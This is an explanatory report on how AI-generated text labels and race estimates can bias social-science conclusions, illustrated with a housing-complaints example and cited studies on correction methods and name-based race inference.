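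Törnberg thinks that comparing AI labels with human ones on small samples is unlikely to reveal racial bias. The arithmetic supports this for moderate biases, but not for the largest ones in the same study. If a model called most standard English texts professional and hardly any AAVE ones, about ten texts of each kind would be enough to reveal the bias, provided that the person checking disagreed with the model's labels.

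### Refugees and their neighbours

Errors of this kind have changed the results of a real study. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) examined interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi neighbours about their hopes for their children. Trained sociologists had labelled 789 of the 2,407 interviews. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) applied the same 19 labels, and 90.9% of its judgments were correct.

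According to the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low ambitions for their children's education significantly more often than their neighbours did. According to ChatGPT's labels, refugees did so less often than their neighbours, but the difference was not significant. ChatGPT's labels also showed that parents had low ambitions significantly more often for their sons than for their daughters, which the sociologists' labels did not support.

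The 90.9% accuracy overstates ChatGPT's performance, because many of the labels were rare and a model that never applied them would usually be right. On a stricter score that gives no credit for correctly leaving a label off, ChatGPT averaged 0.41 out of 1. The interviews were also machine-translated from Bengali, which may have added errors. Current models would probably do better, but the case shows that labels with high overall accuracy can still reverse a conclusion about two groups.

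### How often AI labels change a conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this problem. The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as judging whether a tweet is a joke or whether a party manifesto leans left. Eighteen models labelled the texts using five to seven versions of each task's prompt, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two sets of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of AI labels. They counted a conclusion based on AI labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

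| Source of labels | Found a difference that human labels did not | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to cases with and without a difference in the human labels. With random labels, the analysis missed almost every real difference but rarely found a false one, because the labeling errors were unrelated to which set a text belonged to. False differences were more than three times as common with GPT-4o's labels, which suggests that its errors did vary between the sets.

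High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement among the human labellers did not predict the risk.

Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. The style of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation that the researchers could account for, so no style was much safer on average, but trying many combinations still gives more chances of a false finding.

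These rates probably overstate the risk with current models. Baumann and colleagues used models from the GPT-4o period and limited each answer to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room for reasoning. They also counted a result as wrong even if it only just crossed the 5% significance threshold, and errors were most common near that threshold. The study compared texts grouped by keywords or by details such as the author's gender, so it doesn't measure how often racial bias changes a conclusion.

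Baumann and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with several models and prompts. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) similarly notes that the choice of model determines the pattern of errors in the labels. But all 19 models Törnberg tested were biased against AAVE when judging professional tone, so switching models would not remove that bias.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

A person can label a random sample of the texts and use it to correct the rest. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. In their simulation, 90% of the AI labels were right, but without correction the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

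Count a clear message as 1 and an unclear one as 0. Messages that nobody checks keep the AI's label. In simplified form, the others become:

corrected label = AI label + (human label − AI label) ÷ chance of being checked

If the manager checks one message in ten, a clear message that the AI labelled unclear counts as 0 + 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. It stands in for about ten such errors, nine of which nobody looked at. Averaged over each group in the example, the correction gives:

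Standard English: 58% + (60% − 58%) = 60%

AAVE: 44% + (60% − 44%) = 60%

The false gap disappears, and the method would work no matter how biased the AI labels were. The full version replaces the AI label with a statistical prediction of the human label, which makes the result more precise.

The manager must draw the sample at random and know each message's chance of selection. It is fine to draw 200 messages from each dialect if the manager records those chances, but not to check only the messages that look odd.

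The correction is right on average, but any single corrected estimate is imprecise. With 200 human-checked messages per dialect in a very large dataset, the corrected gap would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The margin would be nearly 10 points using the human labels alone, so the AI labels do make the estimate more precise, though by less than their number suggests.

When Baumann and colleagues tested such corrections, false positives fell to about the rate that the significance test is designed to allow. But because of this lack of precision, the share of missed differences rose by as much as 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and AI labels. Using only 1,000 human labels had the lowest overall risk of error, about 20%.

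A non-expert manager can have an AI analyst write the code for the correction, and can read 400 short messages in a little over three hours at half a minute each. But the manager has to know that the check is necessary.

### When the human labels share the bias

Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate human labels. Suppose the person checking makes no mistakes with standard English but recognizes only 80% of the clear messages in AAVE. That person will label 48% of the AAVE messages as clear when 60% are, so the correction will raise the AI's figure only from 44% to 48%. A false gap of 12 points will remain, and the human check will appear to confirm it. If the person made exactly the same errors as the AI, the check would find none of them.

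Human labels can depend on who provides them. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed human judgments of whether tweets were sexist. A Black annotator's odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times a White annotator's, while a Latino annotator's odds were about half a White annotator's. The tweet itself mattered much more, since the annotators' backgrounds and unexplained error together accounted for only 8% of the variation.

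AI labels may also match some people's judgments better than others'. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of individual people in three datasets. The model's error rates were mostly similar across groups, but in the dataset with the largest gap, it disagreed with Black evaluators 38% of the time and with evaluators from other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. The researchers singled out that dataset because of its gap, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

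Neither study tested whether people mislabel AAVE. Törnberg cites earlier research in which text classifiers disproportionately flagged AAVE as toxic. Such classifiers usually learn from human labels, so biased labels are one possible cause. The housing manager could ask colleagues who speak AAVE to label some of the same messages and see where the readers disagree. The repair worker's experience can settle a question such as whether a message is clear enough to act on. Other questions, such as whether a message sounds professional, may have no correct answer, and for those the analysis should report whose judgment it used.

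### Race as a column in the data

Bias can also enter an analysis when race is one of the variables, because the analyst has to decide how to code it, which groups to compare and how to explain any differences. Few researchers have tested how AI analysts make these choices, and the closest studies each cover only part of the process.

Many datasets don't record race, so analysts estimate it from names. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, asked six models to make these estimates instead. The test used 10,000 Florida voters who had stated their own race, split equally among four groups.

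The last column of the table applies these results to the housing example, where Black tenants really wait two days longer. The calculation assumes that every tenant the method misclassifies goes into the other group.

| Method | White voters identified | Black voters identified | Gap it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4% | 81.7% | 1.4 days |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.6% | 48.9% | 1.0 day |
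| BISG | 86.8% | 48.8% | 0.8 days |

All three methods would understate the gap, because each puts some Black tenants in the White group and some White tenants in the Black group. The AI models would understate it less than the usual method, BISG, and the better one much less. The errors are also systematic. BISG tends to misclassify minorities as White when they live in wealthier neighbourhoods, and Dasanaike found that the AI models reduced this problem.

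Extra information can make a model's guesses about race more accurate but distort an analysis that uses them. Giving a model each voter's party registration raised the best accuracy to 86.7%. But anyone who then used those guesses to compare the parties' support among Black and White voters would partly be measuring the model's assumptions about how each group votes.

A safer approach is to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group. In *ℓBISG* (Chasalow and Dasanaike, 2026), a language model lists names typical of each group, and a statistical method combines the lists with local population figures to produce these probabilities. The probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of belonging to a group did belong to it. Estimates of racial disparities were about as precise as those from existing methods. A non-expert who asks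 a chat assistant to "add a race column" will probably get a single guess per person instead.

The choice of comparison group can also determine the result. Suppose the city has equal numbers of Black and Asian tenants, and the average wait is 12 days for Black tenants, 8 for Asian tenants and 10 for White tenants. An analyst who compared "non-White" tenants with White tenants would find no gap, because both groups would average 10 days.

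*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) comes closest to testing the explanation. California's Racial Justice Act lets defendants challenge a sentence with statistics on racial disparities. Komarla founded Redo.io, a free service that uses ordinary code to calculate these statistics from 95,000 prison records and GPT-5-mini to write the report. The lawyer, not the AI, chooses the comparison group and decides which cases are similar.

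People with some training in statistics scored 30 reports from 0 to 1. The AI got a perfect score for attributing disparities to systemic causes rather than to any group's criminality, but the prompt had told it to do so, and prison records alone can't establish the cause. A housing manager who didn't include that instruction might get a different explanation. The reports scored lowest, at about 0.6, on explaining what small or unbalanced samples meant for the result, which is where a reader without training most needs help.

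Models also tend to use race like any other column unless told not to. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, had ten models write code to predict outcomes such as creditworthiness or reoffending. The code used sensitive details such as race, sex and age about 88% of the time. Llama 3.3 kept 89.1% of these details but only 11.0% of irrelevant ones such as favourite colour. Bui and colleagues call this a deliberate choice, but the models may have kept whatever seemed likely to improve the prediction, which the prompt allowed. A general request to avoid bias made little difference.

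The housing manager's task is different because a study of racial disparities needs the race column, so a model that dropped it would be useless. For this task, the model should prompt the user to explain what the column is for, but Bui and colleagues did not test whether models do this.

### Whether the bias is large enough to matter

The measured racial biases in labels that come from names are often too small to change a result. The table shows the false difference between Black and White tenants that each of four average gaps from Törnberg would create, assuming that the groups don't really differ, that every message carries a name, and that 30% of Black tenants' messages are in AAVE.

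| Cue and label | Gap in Törnberg's test | False gap between tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Black name, "aggressive" | +1.2 points | +1.2 points |
| Black name, "self-disciplined" | −6.0 points | −6.0 points |
| AAVE, "angry" | +15.3 points | +4.6 points |
| AAVE, "professional tone" | −77.4 points | −23.2 points |

With 1,000 messages in each group, a gap of about 4.4 points is always statistically significant. The effect of a Black name on "aggressive" is far smaller than that, and most of the other name effects are nearly as small. They could still change whether a borderline result is significant, or produce a false finding in a larger dataset. If the model labels about 10% of messages as aggressive, a gap of 1.2 points becomes significant at around 5,000 messages per group. The manager can also prevent the problem by deleting the names before the model reads the messages.

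An analyst can't remove dialect from a message without rewriting it, and the gaps for dialect are large enough to create a false finding even when most Black tenants write in standard English. Everyday AAVE may contain fewer dialect features than Törnberg's texts. If it produced only a quarter of the measured effect, the false gap in professional tone would still be 5.8 points, enough to pass the test. The false gap in anger would be 1.1 points, about the same as the effect of a Black name on the label "aggressive".
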